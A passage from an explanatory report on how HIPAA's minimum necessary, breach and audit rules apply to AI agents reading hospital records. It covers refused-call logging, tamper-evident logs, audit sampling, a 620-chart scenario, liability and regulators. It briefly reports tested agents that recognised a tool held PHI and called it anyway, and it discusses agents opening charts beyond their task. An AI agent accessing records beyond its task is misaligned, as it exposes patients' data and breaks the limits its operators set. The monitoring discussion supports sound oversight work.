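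In 2010, more than 60% of the comments on the question opposed including the purpose in an accounting, partly because recording it would have meant extra work for staff. This objection is weaker for agents because an agent usually starts with a task, and the hospital's software can copy the purpose from the work queue.

Hospitals also need to specify these fields when they buy a system. The only fields FHIR requires in an AuditEvent are the type of event, the time, at least one participant and the system that reported it. A product can therefore produce valid entries that omit the patient and the purpose.

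### Logging refused calls

The log should include tool calls that the system refused. The Security Rule's definition of a security incident includes attempted unauthorised access, and the rule requires organisations to document known or suspected incidents. If the system blocks an agent from opening a chart outside its permissions, the attempt may count as an incident even though the agent received no PHI.

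It is less clear whether every refusal counts as a security incident. If a gate blocks a note that the agent's role covers but its task does not need, the hospital could reasonably call that a routine control. The distinction matters to vendors because a business associate must report security incidents to the covered entity. If a vendor's gate refuses hundreds of calls a day, the BAA should specify which refusals the vendor must report individually and which it can summarise.

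Lee and colleagues also recommend allowing a refusal to be overridden if someone attests to the reason and the override is logged. They warn that staff who have no legitimate way to challenge a block may look for ways around it.

### The log is also PHI

A detailed log creates another set of patient records to protect, because the logged prompts and tool results contain whatever the agent read. Even an entry with no clinical text can reveal something sensitive, such as the fact that a named patient has psychiatric notes.

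Full logging can also record the same information many times, because the program sends all the accumulated text back to the model at each step. Suppose a task takes ten tool calls and each one returns a note. The model receives one note after the first call, two after the second and ten after the last. A log of every input would contain 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies of notes, although the agent opened only ten.

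Hospitals can reduce this by logging references to records instead of their content. A reference identifies the record and its version, so a reviewer who needs the text can open it in the EHR. This works only if the EHR keeps old versions and the tool passes the record to the agent unchanged. If the tool extracts a few sentences from a note, a reference to the note doesn't show which sentences the agent received.

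Another option is to store a hash, a short string computed from the text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changed text almost certainly produces a different one. A reviewer can therefore use the hash to check whether a saved copy matches what the agent received, but can't recover a lost note from it.

Hashes do not always hide the data. There are at most a billion nine-digit Social Security numbers, so someone who obtained a plain hash of one could try every number until one matched. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

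Neupane and colleagues propose two logs. The interaction log contains policy decisions, redactions and users' questions with identifiers removed. The system also stores the model's outputs in both raw and redacted form for investigations. The decision log records whether the system allowed or denied each access, and cryptographic hashing protects its entries from tampering.

Separating the logs lets a reviewer check most access without reading clinical text. But the raw outputs still contain the PHI that the system redacted, so the hospital has to protect it. The outputs also don't show what the agent read but left out, so the decision log matters more for checking access. In the paper's formal notation, each access log entry records who requested which data and when. A hospital would need to add the task and purpose.

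Tamper protection usually works by including the hash of the previous entry in each new one. If someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. The mismatch reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it, and an intruder who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate the hashes. The hospital should therefore keep a recent hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. Tallam reports that this kind of protection worked as designed in a test implementation.

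A log that nobody can alter is a poor place for clinical text, because the hospital or vendor may later need to delete the text. It is safer to keep decisions and references in that log for six years, and prompts and tool results in a separate encrypted store for a much shorter time. The hospital can keep the prompts and results longer for a run under investigation, since references alone may not show exactly what the agent received.

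HHS advises organisations to strictly limit access to audit trails. Reading them is a use of PHI, usually for health care operations, so the minimum necessary standard applies to the reviewers. A privacy officer could start with the decision log and open the stored text only for suspicious runs. The same limit should apply to engineers, including the vendor's, who use the logs to fix faults.

### From staff snooping to agents

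Hospitals commonly look for snooping by comparing the access log with other information. Their software may flag an employee who opens the chart of a colleague, a celebrity, or someone who shares the employee's surname or address. It can also flag employees who open far more charts than others in the same job, or who open charts of patients with no appointment or bill in their department. A privacy officer then asks the employee for an explanation.

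These checks address problems like the one HHS's 2025 proposal cites at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, where employees used their logins to open medical records without a job-related purpose.

An agent has no neighbours or colleagues to be curious about, so checks based on personal connections apply only to the employee who gave it the task, and only if the log identifies that employee. An agent's volume is better compared with that of other runs of the same task, since a clerk's volume is no guide to an agent that may read thousands of charts as part of its normal work. If most knee-scan requests involve about 12 entries, a run that opened 200 deserves a closer look.

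Of the methods used to audit employees' access, checking for a work-related reason carries over best to agents. For each read, software can check whether the patient had an open task and whether the hospital's policy lists that kind of record for that task. The hospital can apply this check to every entry because the log contains the task, whereas with employees the software often has to infer the reason from appointments and bills. The check still depends on the policy, however, and if the policy allows all visit notes, the check will not flag an agent that reads a psychiatric consultation note unnecessarily.

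Large volumes also produce many false alarms. At PhysicianBench's average of 27 tool calls per task, 2,000 tasks a day would produce 54,000 calls, and a rule that wrongly flagged 1% of them would create 540 false alarms a day. The hospital can group alerts by task and review the most serious ones first, such as those where the agent opened another patient's chart.

Automated rules miss some problems, so people should also review a random sample of runs. If an agent takes unneeded data in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that a sample of n runs includes at least one of them is:

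1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10%, a sample of 30 runs has about a 96% chance of including at least one faulty run. If p is 0.1%, the chance falls to about 3%, and the hospital would need to sample roughly 3,000 runs to reach 95%. At 2,000 tasks a day, that rarer fault would still affect about two runs daily. Small samples can therefore find common faults but will usually miss rare ones. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises unneeded data when it appears.

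An agent's faults can spread faster than an employee's bad habits, because one change to a tool or model can cause the same unnecessary read in every run. The hospital should therefore do more reviews after an update. When a review finds such a fault, the hospital has to correct the tool or narrow the agent's permissions, because disciplining the clerk will not fix it. It then has to search the log for other runs that used the faulty version.

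## When is an agent's excess access a breach, and who is liable?

An AI agent does not necessarily cause a breach by opening a chart it did not need. The definition in 45 CFR 164.402 covers only access that the Privacy Rule does not permit, and even then the organisation may be able to show that it does not have to notify patients.

### Access that the Privacy Rule does not permit

eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* defines a breach as an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the PHI's security or privacy. HHS explained in the Federal Register's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013) that HIPAA's existing terms "use" and "disclosure" already cover "acquisition" and "access." When an agent reads a record inside the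 hospital, the hospital therefore has to decide whether the Privacy Rule permitted that use.

An agent that reads a patient record it didn't need usually hasn't violated HIPAA if it stayed within the access that the hospital's policy properly gives its role, so there is no potential breach to assess.

A hospital that gives a billing agent an access token that covers every patient's chart may violate the role-based rule immediately, but no breach occurs until the agent opens something it should not.

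The duty to notify does not cover PHI that the organisation had secured by encryption, but encrypted storage rarely helps when an agent retrieves more than it should, because the record system decrypts a chart before returning it.

### Minimum necessary violations can be breaches

Once a hospital finds an impermissible use or disclosure, the rule presumes a breach. The hospital must notify patients unless it can show that an exception applies or that there is a low probability that the PHI was compromised. It must also keep the documents that support its conclusion.

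HHS added this presumption in 2013. Its 2009 interim rule had required notice only if the incident posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to the patient. About 60 public comments supported that test and about 10 opposed it, according to the HHS commentary that Bricker Graydon reproduces. HHS dropped the test anyway, partly because some organisations might have read it as a higher threshold than HHS intended. HHS also declined to require notice after every violation, because it thought routine notices about trivial incidents could make patients anxious and eventually indifferent.

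Many commenters worried that violations of the minimum necessary standard would trigger these duties. HHS refused to exempt such violations, writing that they "may qualify as breaches" and that organisations must evaluate them like any other impermissible use or disclosure. HHS added that if the excess PHI stayed inside the organisation or went only to a business associate, the fact that no third party acquired it may support a finding that the probability of compromise is low.

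HHS also reasoned that organisations write their own minimum necessary policies and so can tell when someone has violated them. For an agent, this is true only if the policy is specific. If a policy allows an agent "the information needed for billing", a privacy officer has little to compare with the agent's access log.

In the same rulemaking, HHS said it would consider using its HITECH Act guidance on the minimum necessary standard to explain how that standard and the breach rule interact. HHS appears never to have issued that guidance.

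### Exceptions written for people

The definition of a breach has three exceptions:

1. The good-faith exception covers unintentional acquisition, access or use by a workforce member, or by a person acting under the organisation's authority. The person must have acted in good faith and within the scope of that authority, and no further impermissible use or disclosure may follow.
2. The colleague exception covers an inadvertent disclosure from one authorised person to another at the same organisation, again with no further misuse.
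3. The no-retention exception covers a disclosure to someone who, the organisation believes in good faith, could not reasonably have kept the information.

The good-faith exception applies to workforce members and other people, and an AI agent is neither, so a hospital that invokes it has to rely on a person's conduct. This is easiest when an employee gave the agent its task. If a clerk asks about one claim and the agent opens five charts, the hospital can argue that the clerk reached the other four by accident, as if by mistyping a patient number. If the agent runs overnight without an employee's request, the hospital has no clerk whose conduct it can cite.

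A vendor can make the argument more directly. HIPAA counts a corporation as a person, and HHS's commentary extends the exception to business associates and their subcontractors. An outside vendor's overnight agent therefore fits the wording of the exception better than one the hospital built itself, because a hospital does not act under its own authority. HHS is very unlikely to have intended that difference. A hospital could try to bring its own agent within the exception by naming the employee responsible for it.

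The meaning of "unintentional" is also debatable when a model selects the tool call. In Lee and colleagues' tests, some models produced text identifying a tool as holding PHI and called it anyway. The word more naturally refers to what people intended, so the access was unintentional if nobody at the hospital wanted the extra charts opened, but not if an employee told the agent to pull everything it could find. Good faith also becomes harder to claim after the first incident, since an organisation that knows about a fault and keeps running the agent has accepted the result.

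Scope of authority is the weakest point in the case for applying the exception to an agent. HHS's 2009 commentary gave the example of a billing employee who opens an email that a nurse sent to the wrong address, then alerts the nurse and deletes it. The exception covers that employee, but not a receptionist who looks through files to learn about a friend's treatment. An agent that opens charts it doesn't need while doing its assigned work is more like the billing employee. But the hospital's own policy may have put those charts outside the agent's authority, in which case the comparison fails.

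The other two exceptions help less. HHS wrote the colleague exception for cases such as disclosure to a doctor who has staff privileges at a hospital but is not in its workforce. The no-retention exception applies, for example, when a nurse hands a patient the wrong discharge papers and takes them back before the patient can read them. Unlike that patient, a model provider that promises to delete text immediately could have kept it, so its claim to the exception is weaker than that of a provider whose hardware prevents it from storing anything.

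HHS judges whether a breach exception applies as of the time the organisation discovers and evaluates the incident. Later misuse of the PHI is a separate incident. For example, a hospital might correctly decide that an agent's accidental read was not a breach, but leave the notes in the agent's memory. If one patient's diagnosis then appeared in another patient's letter, that would be a breach.

### Four factors for deciding whether anyone compromised the PHI

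If no exception applies, the organisation can still avoid notice through a risk assessment. It must consider at least:

- the nature and extent of the PHI, including how easily someone could identify the patients
- the unauthorised person who used the PHI or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk

HHS illustrated each factor. Compromise is more likely when the information includes Social Security numbers or detailed clinical histories, and less likely when the recipient has its own duty to protect health information. If a forensic examination of a stolen laptop later shows that nobody opened the files, nobody acquired the PHI, whereas a stranger who opens a misaddressed letter has acquired it. An organisation can reduce the risk by getting a reliable assurance that the recipient has destroyed the information.

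A hospital must assess impermissible internal uses of PHI as well as impermissible disclosures, though it may take into account that the PHI never left the organisation. Some commenters wanted HHS to exempt internal uses for that reason, but HHS disagreed.

In silent access, no human viewed the PHI, but the agent did retrieve it. Because the regulation's wording is "acquired or viewed", retrieval alone seems to be enough. The laptop example doesn't help the hospital, because here a program did open the files. The hospital has better arguments about who had the PHI and what happened to the copies.

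An organisation can also skip the assessment and notify everyone affected, which is simpler and, for a small incident, may be cheaper than an investigation.

### An agent reads 620 charts

Suppose a hospital hires a vendor to run an agent that checks unpaid claims overnight. The hospital's policy lets the agent open the charts of patients with an open claim. One night there are 40 such patients, but an update to the vendor's search tool has removed the filter that limits the agent to their charts, so it reads those 40 charts and 580 others. It writes 40 correct claim notes and reveals nothing about the other patients. The company that provides the model has signed a BAA with the vendor.

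1. The 40 reads were permissible. The other 580 patients had no open claim, so the agent had no billing purpose for opening their charts, and those reads broke the Privacy Rule.
2. The rule now presumes a breach affecting 580 patients.
3. The vendor can invoke the good-faith exception. Nobody intended the reads, and no further misuse followed. But the hospital's policy excluded those charts, so it would be unwise to rely on this alone.
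4. In the risk assessment, the names and full visit notes count against the hospital. HIPAA binds both the vendor and the model provider, which counts in its favour. The vendor also deletes the agent's working text and memory and gets written confirmation that the model provider has kept no copy.

The hospital could reasonably conclude that the probability of compromise was low and it need not notify anyone. To prove this, it needs logs of which charts the agent opened and everything the agent sent to outside tools, along with the confirmations of deletion. Forty clean claim notes would prove very little, because the agent could have put another patient's name into a web search without mentioning it in them. If the logs are missing, the presumption of breach stands and the hospital has to notify.

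A slightly different policy could also end the analysis at the first step. If all 620 patients had open claims and the policy covered them, the agent would probably have stayed within its role, even though it had only 40 claims to check that night.

### The same night without a BAA

If the vendor had switched to a cheaper model whose provider had not signed a BAA, the Privacy Rule would not have allowed the vendor to send that provider any PHI. Sending the text of the 40 charts that the agent was supposed to read would therefore also have been an impermissible disclosure.

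| | Model provider with a BAA | Model provider without a BAA |
|---|---|---|
| Patients affected | 580 | 620 |
| Good-faith exception | Arguable, since a fault caused the reads | Hard to invoke, since the vendor chose where to send the text |
| Who had the PHI | Companies with duties under both HIPAA and a contract | A company that may not know it holds PHI |
| Copies | The contract limits use and retention | The provider may have kept the text or trained a model on it |
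| Reducing the risk | Deletion under existing terms | Assurances sought afterwards |
| Likely result | No notice, if the logs are complete | Notice, unless there is strong proof of deletion |

A missing business associate agreement (BAA) does not always mean that an organisation must give notice of a breach. HHS accepts assurances that the organisation obtains from the recipient after the disclosure. It declined to limit these to recipients covered by HIPAA, but warned that some third parties' assurances may not be sufficient. Signing a BAA afterwards might reduce the risk from then on, but it would not make the earlier disclosure permissible.

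In a comparable case in October 2026, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). It also offered credit monitoring.

### Deadlines for the vendor and the hospital

Suppose a vendor engineer notices the fault on 1 March 2027, and the incident turns out to require notice. The vendor must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay, and by 30 April at the latest. It must also identify each affected patient, as far as possible. If the vendor reports the incident on 20 March, the hospital's own 60-day limit normally ends on 19 May.

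The hospital has less time if the vendor is its legal agent. The rule then treats the hospital as knowing what the vendor knows, so the hospital's deadline is also 30 April. If the vendor waited until that day to report, the hospital would have to write to its patients the same day. A hospital can avoid this by using the BAA to require notice within a few days.

A hospital has at most 60 days to notify patients of a breach, and if it has everything it needs after two weeks, it should notify them then. The period starts when someone first knows of the incident, even if nobody yet knows whether it is a breach. In 2013, HHS rejected commenters' requests for 120 days or for a period that began only after the investigation.

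The period can also start before anyone knows about the breach, on the day the organisation would have known through reasonable diligence. HHS will consider whether there were warning signs that a careful organisation would have investigated. If the hospital's monitoring software flagged the run on 20 February and nobody opened the alert, OCR could treat that day as the date of discovery.

The number of patients determines who else must hear about it. The thresholds for HHS and the media differ slightly:

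| Patients affected | Notice to HHS | Notice to the media |
|---|---|---|
| 580, all in one state | At the same time as the patients | Yes |
| 580, split equally between two states | At the same time as the patients | No |
| Exactly 500, all in one state | At the same time as the patients | No |
| 490 | Within 60 days after the end of the year, so by 29 February 2028 | No |

A hospital must notify HHS promptly of a breach that involves 500 or more people, but it must notify the media only if the breach involves more than 500 residents of one state or jurisdiction. A good log can lower the count and so change how public the incident becomes. If the hospital could show that 90 of the 580 patients did have open claims, the breach would involve 490 people, and the hospital could wait until the following year to notify HHS.

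### Whom OCR can penalise

HIPAA makes the hospital and the vendor each liable for their own violations. If both are responsible for the same violation, HHS can penalise both under eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties*. In the 620-chart case, OCR could fault the hospital for giving the vendor a connection that opened every chart, and the vendor for using PHI in a way the BAA did not allow. If the model provider had no BAA, the vendor would be primarily at fault for that.

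The hospital may also have to pay for the vendor's violation. Section 160.402(c) makes a covered entity liable for the acts of its legal agents, including employees and business associates, when they act within the scope of the agency. A business associate is liable in the same way for its subcontractors.

Whether a vendor is a hospital's legal agent depends mainly on whether the hospital has the right to control how the vendor does the work. HHS looks at whether the hospital has authority to give instructions as the work proceeds. If the hospital can only amend the contract or sue, the vendor is generally not its agent. If the contract requires the vendor to follow the hospital's directions, the vendor generally is its agent, even if the hospital never gives any. A vendor called an "independent contractor" can still be an agent.

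Expertise also affects whether a contractor is a provider's legal agent. HHS gives the example of a small provider that hires a firm to de-identify records. The firm is unlikely to be a legal agent, because the provider would not know how to direct the work. A clinic that buys an AI agent it does not understand could make the same argument about the vendor.

Many AI products complicate this test by letting the customer change the agent's instructions at any time. A hospital that edits a prompt is probably using a product, and probably controls the vendor only if the vendor's staff must act on its directions, though one could argue that editing the prompt is itself control over the vendor's work. HHS's guidance predates such products and does not resolve the question.

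A hospital would not escape liability just because its vendor disobeyed instructions. In HHS's view, a legal agent that discloses more than the minimum necessary to a health plan for payment is likely still acting within the scope of the agency, even if it was clearly instructed not to. Conduct falls outside that scope when it serves only the agent's own interests or a third party's. A vendor that copied charts to train a product for other customers might well be acting outside it.

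The argument that helps a hospital avoid giving breach notice can weaken its position on liability. If the hospital says that its vendor read the 580 charts in good faith and within the vendor's authority, it goes some way towards admitting that the vendor acted within the scope of the agency. The two phrases are not identical, but they are close enough that a lawyer should read both documents before the hospital sends either to OCR.

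An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because the common law defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in ways nobody expected. This leaves a hospital with fewer defences. When an employee looks up a former spouse's records, the hospital can argue that the employee acted for private reasons, outside the scope of the job. It cannot argue this about software, because the software's access counts as access by the hospital or the vendor.

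### What a penalty could cost

Penalties rise with culpability. The amounts below come from HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), and the last column comes from HIPAA Guide's *HHS Increases Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts for 2025*.

| Culpability | Minimum per violation | Official yearly cap | Yearly cap under the 2019 notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and would not have known with reasonable diligence | $145 | $2,190,294 | $36,506 |
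| Reasonable cause, without willful neglect | $1,461 | $2,190,294 | $146,053 |
| Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $2,190,294 | $365,052 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

The official maximum per violation is $73,011, except in the last row, where it equals the yearly cap. Each cap applies to violations of one requirement in a calendar year. These amounts normally rise with inflation, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment because a government shutdown had left it without the necessary data, according to Verisk's *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

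HHS has two sets of caps because it changed its interpretation of the HITECH Act. It first read the Act as allowing the top cap at every level of culpability. In its *Notification of Enforcement Discretion Regarding HIPAA Civil Money Penalties* (2019), it decided that the better reading gave each level its own cap. It has applied the lower caps since then without amending the regulation. HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, reports that OCR has not rescinded the notice, but HHS could withdraw it because it creates no legal rights.

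HHS generally counts an impermissible use as one violation per patient. At the minimum rate for reasonable cause, 580 charts would come to 580 × $1,461 = $847,380, which the 2019 cap reduces to $146,053. HHS counts a continuing failure, such as a lack of safeguards, as one violation per day, with a separate cap. If the vendor's connection had been too broad for 90 days, that could add 90 × $1,461 = $131,490. OCR could not double the first sum by citing both sections that contain the minimum necessary standard, because the regulation forbids separate penalties for a specific rule and a more general version of it in the same subpart.

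The hospital may owe no penalty, because HHS cannot impose one if the violation was not due to willful neglect and the organisation corrected it within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. The vendor in the invented case could restore the filter in an afternoon. The regulation does not define "corrected". The fairer test seems to be whether the organisation repaired the fault and dealt with the copies, though one could argue that a read that has already happened cannot be corrected. The 30 days may run out before a hospital that never reviews its logs notices the violation, because the period starts when it should have known.

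The level of culpability will often depend on what warnings the hospital had. Lee and colleagues, among others, have published tests in which agents retrieve data they don't need, so a hospital that gives an agent every chart and never checks what it opens will struggle to show that it couldn't have known of the risk. Willful neglect includes "reckless indifference" to the rules. Giving an agent that access without checking its use is probably not reckless by itself, but ignoring an alert from the hospital's own monitoring software for three months might be.

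When HHS sets a penalty, it also considers the number of patients affected, how long the violation lasted, any physical, financial or reputational harm, and the organisation's past compliance, size and finances. If an agent read records overnight and no human saw them, there would be little harm. HHS has six years from the violation to start a case.

### Indemnities

HIPAA determines whom OCR can penalise, but the companies can divide the cost by contract. An indemnity, which is one party's promise to cover another's losses, doesn't transfer the legal duty. A hospital with a full indemnity must still notify its patients and answer to OCR, and then try to recover the money.

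HIPAA does not require a BAA to contain an indemnification clause. If it does contain one, the wording of the trigger matters a great deal for AI agents. A clause that covers only a "breach" would pay nothing in the 620-chart case if the hospital found a low probability of compromise, even if the hospital had spent weeks with lawyers and forensic specialists reaching that conclusion. A hospital would do better with a clause that covers the cost of investigating any use the BAA did not permit.

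Liability caps also affect who pays for a breach. IBM put the average cost of a health care data breach at $6.64 million in 2026 (Diaz, 2026, *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*). That average is a poor guide to the cost of an agent silently reading extra records internally. But if a vendor caps its liability at one year's fees, say $300,000, the hospital would bear nearly all the cost of an average breach. If the vendor accepted a similar cap from its model provider, it could not recover much either.

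Vendors can also fairly refuse to pay for losses caused by a hospital's own choices, such as telling the agent to read every chart or switching off a check on tool calls. The parties therefore need a record of who changed which setting and when.

### What OCR has punished

OCR's main cases on excess internal access involve access by people. In 2011, UCLA's health system paid $865,500 to settle allegations that employees had looked at celebrities' records. In 2017, Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million over access to the records of about 115,000 people. For about a year, someone had logged in every day as a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office, and Memorial had failed to review its activity logs. Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital paid $240,000 in 2023 after 23 security guards opened the records of 419 patients. Montefiore Medical Center paid $4.75 million in 2024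 after an employee sold patients' data.

These cases ended in settlements, so no court tested OCR's reading of the rules. The settlement amounts were only weakly related to the number of patients. Memorial's case most resembles an agent using a shared account, because the access looked routine and one login was used to open many records until somebody examined the logs.

More recently, OCR has concentrated on failures to analyze risk. The Security Rule requires an accurate and thorough analysis of the risks to electronic PHI. In October 2024, OCR announced an enforcement initiative on missing or inadequate risk analyses, starting with a $90,000 settlement with an Oklahoma ambulance service after a ransomware attack. A risk analysis that doesn't cover an AI agent may be the most likely way for the agent to cost a hospital money. An investigator who receives a report about an agent can ask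 for the risk analysis. If the analysis predates the agent or omits it, OCR can prove a violation without deciding whether any particular read was necessary.

### A limit from the Fifth Circuit

In *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021), a federal appeals court threw out a HIPAA penalty of $4,348,000. A thief had stolen an unencrypted laptop, and staff had lost two unencrypted USB drives. Together the devices held data on about 35,000 people. The Fifth Circuit found the penalty arbitrary and unlawful for four reasons:

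- The encryption rule required the hospital to have "a mechanism" for encryption. The hospital had one, even though employees did not always use it.
- Losing data is not disclosing it. A disclosure requires an affirmative act that releases PHI to someone outside the organisation, and HHS had not shown that anyone outside received it.
- HHS had not penalised other organisations for similar losses and could not explain the difference.
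- HHS had applied the wrong yearly caps. The statute limited penalties for reasonable cause to $100,000 a year before inflation.

The ruling is binding only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but organisations elsewhere can cite it. Its reading of "a mechanism" would help a hospital whose gate failed once, because the hospital could argue that the access control rules require a working system, not a perfect one. It would help much less if the hospital had no gate and relied on an instruction in the prompt.

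The court's reasoning about disclosure in the stolen laptop case does not apply to most cases where an agent reads more than it needs. An agent that opens 580 charts internally has used the PHI, and an impermissible use is a violation even without disclosure. If the agent sends the text to an outside model provider, it releases the PHI by an affirmative act, which the court did not find in the laptop case.

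### States and patients

State attorneys general can also enforce HIPAA. The HITECH Act lets them sue on behalf of residents for an injunction or for damages of $100 per violation, up to $25,000 a year for violations of one requirement. Damages for 580 charts would be $58,000 without the cap and $25,000 with it. States can often seek more under their own consumer protection and data breach laws.

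HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. They can complain to OCR, but any lawsuit must rest on other law, usually state law. In *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2014), Connecticut's Supreme Court held that HIPAA does not block a negligence claim over medical records and may help show how careful the provider should have been. Where courts accept this, a patient's lawyer could use the minimum necessary standard as evidence of how the hospital should have limited its agent's access.

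Patients have won lawsuits over excess access by human employees. In *Walgreen Co. v. Hinchy* (2014), an Indiana appeals court upheld a $1.44 million judgment after a pharmacist looked up the prescription records of her husband's former girlfriend. Walgreen had to pay because the jury could find that the pharmacist had acted within the scope of her job. But the patient could show real distress, because the pharmacist's husband had learned what was in the records.

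The 580 patients in the invented case would find it harder to show harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau's files had wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists. The US Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not sue for damages in federal court over those files, because the company had not sent the files to anyone. A hospital would make the same argument about charts that only its agent had read. State courts have their own rules on who can sue, so the argument would not always succeed there.

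California's medical privacy law lets patients recover $1,000 each for a negligent release of their records without proving loss, or $580,000 for 580 charts. But in *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014), a state appeals court rejected claims over a stolen computer holding about four million patients' records because nobody had alleged that an unauthorised person viewed them. Patients suing over an agent's excess access would have to persuade a court that a model's processing counts as viewing, or find evidence that a person looked at the output.

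### Incidents and lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

Several recent incidents involved AI companies or tools, but their known causes are familiar. In June 2026, Xsolis, a health care AI company, confirmed that a cyberattack had exposed data on 1.4 million people, including Social Security numbers and health insurance information (Fadilpašić (2026), in *US healthcare AI platform Xsolis confirms data breach that affects 1.4 million*). In 2025, Serviceaide, which sells AI agents for technical support, disclosed that it had left a database containing data on about 483,000 patients of Catholic Health in Buffalo, New York, open to the internet. In the Johns Hopkins incident, a worker chose to upload the data.

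Lawsuits have also challenged what AI tools record. In November 2025, a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that it had used Abridge's transcription tool to record his visit without his consent. The claim concerns how the tool collected information, not which parts of the chart it read.

None of these cases involves an autonomous agent that opened records it didn't need for its task. It is unconfirmed whether OCR has ever imposed a penalty over such an agent. Even if it hasn't, the absence of penalties would be weak evidence about how often agents open records they don't need. OCR began investigating Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in 2018 and settled in 2023, so a case about an agent installed this year might not end before 2031. Many incidents would also never reach OCR, because a hospital that finds a low probability of compromise keeps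 the assessment in its own files.

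## What have regulators said about AI agents, and what have they left open?

HHS appears to have published nothing that applies the minimum necessary standard to AI agents. In May 2026, HHS's index of HIPAA questions listed 14 about the standard, and none of the index's topics appeared to be AI. HHS's *HIPAA Guidance Materials* covers telehealth and health apps, but apparently not AI. In April, NCVHS, the committee that advises HHS, listed a recommendation that the department seek more information about how AI affects privacy.

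HHS has discussed AI in connection with security and with the sharing of records. Its plainest statement about agents warns organisations against obstructing them.

### OCR on AI and security

According to Morgan Lewis, OCR director Paula Stannard said in her April 2026 speech that organisations should apply the Security Rule to AI as they would to any other technology. The rule's requirements for access rights, logging and risk analysis therefore apply to agents. Besides missing BAAs, she named the risks of data leakage and data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material in the data a model uses.

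Stannard's statement was about the Security Rule, but the minimum necessary standard is part of the Privacy Rule. She also said that OCR was evaluating adjustments to the standard as part of its work on the 2021 Privacy Rule proposal, which was not about agents.

According to the speech, OCR will also extend its enforcement initiative on missing risk analyses to organisations that lack a detailed plan for managing the risks they find. A hospital that records in its risk analysis that the billing agent can open every chart, and then does nothing about it, could be at greater risk of enforcement than before.

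### The Security Rule proposal

HHS's January 2025 proposal to revise the Security Rule would require organisations to keep an inventory of their technology, including AI software that handles electronic PHI, and to cover that software in their risk analysis. In its commentary, HHS said organisations should consider the type and amount of PHI an AI tool accesses, who receives the data, and who receives the output.

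The proposal is probably the closest HHS has come to connecting AI with the minimum necessary standard. A hospital that recorded how much PHI its approvals agent opens would probably ask whether the agent needed that much. But the proposal would only require the hospital to analyse the amount, and the Privacy Rule would still set the limit.

The proposal is not law. Paubox's *Where to get reliable information on AI and HIPAA* (2026), from an email security company, reports that more than 100 hospital and provider groups have asked HHS to withdraw it, citing HHS's own estimate of roughly $9 billion in first-year costs. In November, the trade group for makers of EHR software said the final rule was off HHS's current agenda and delayed until at least July 2027.

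The EHR Association's post *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) objects that parts of the proposal are vague. HHS would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations", without naming a standard or a source. The association accepts that HHS wants rules that will outlast any particular technology, but argues that organisations would have to guess what compliance means and that enforcement would be uneven.

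### The request for information on AI in clinical care

In December 2025, HHS asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care through regulation, payment and research. It received more than 7,000 comments, according to The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Provides Update on its Artificial Intelligence RFI* (2026). At a webinar in mid-2026, HHS officials reported broad agreement on three requests: better coordination between HHS agencies, help with implementation and governance, and guidance on which AI tools work well.

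The officials also said that a federal research agency is developing AI agents to manage heart disease autonomously, and that the Food and Drug Administration is preparing policy proposals on autonomous medical AI. None of the steps The HIPAA Journal reports concerns how much of a chart an agent may read. That question would come up constantly for an agent that managed a patient's heart disease for years, since it would need new results as they arrived and would accumulate a long history of what it had read.

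### Information blocking and automated access

A separate federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, pushes organisations to share records by prohibiting information blocking, which means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The prohibition covers health care providers, developers of certified health IT, and networks that exchange records. It does not cover practices that other law requires or that fit an exception in the regulations. A provider breaks the rule only if it knows that its practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere. Developers and networks face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, before adjustment for inflation, while providers can lose some Medicare payments.

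ONC, the federal health IT office, writes the information blocking rules. In December 2025 it added an answer about automation, which ONC's *Information Blocking Bootcamp 201* (2026) reproduces. According to that answer, interfering with access by automation technologies, including "agentic artificial intelligence", could implicate the rules, because the definition of information blocking is not specific to any means of access. ONC did not give agents a right to every record they request, and the exceptions still apply.

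Later that month, ONC proposed writing this into the regulations in a rule called HTI-5. The definitions of "access" and "use" would have expressly included automated means, among them "autonomous AI systems". Holland & Knight (2026) report that ONC proposed the same change to the definition of "exchange", but according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC only asked for comments on that term.

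A second change would have affected agents that write to records. Under the current rules, an organisation can refuse some third parties' requests to modify records as infeasible. ONC proposed to delete that ground, arguing that secure methods for two-way exchange had matured and that some organisations might misuse the exception.

ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026 without either change. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) amends the regulations on certifying health software and on the national exchange framework, but not the information blocking regulations. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the delay, saying that ONC had taken its concerns seriously and allowed time for more consideration.

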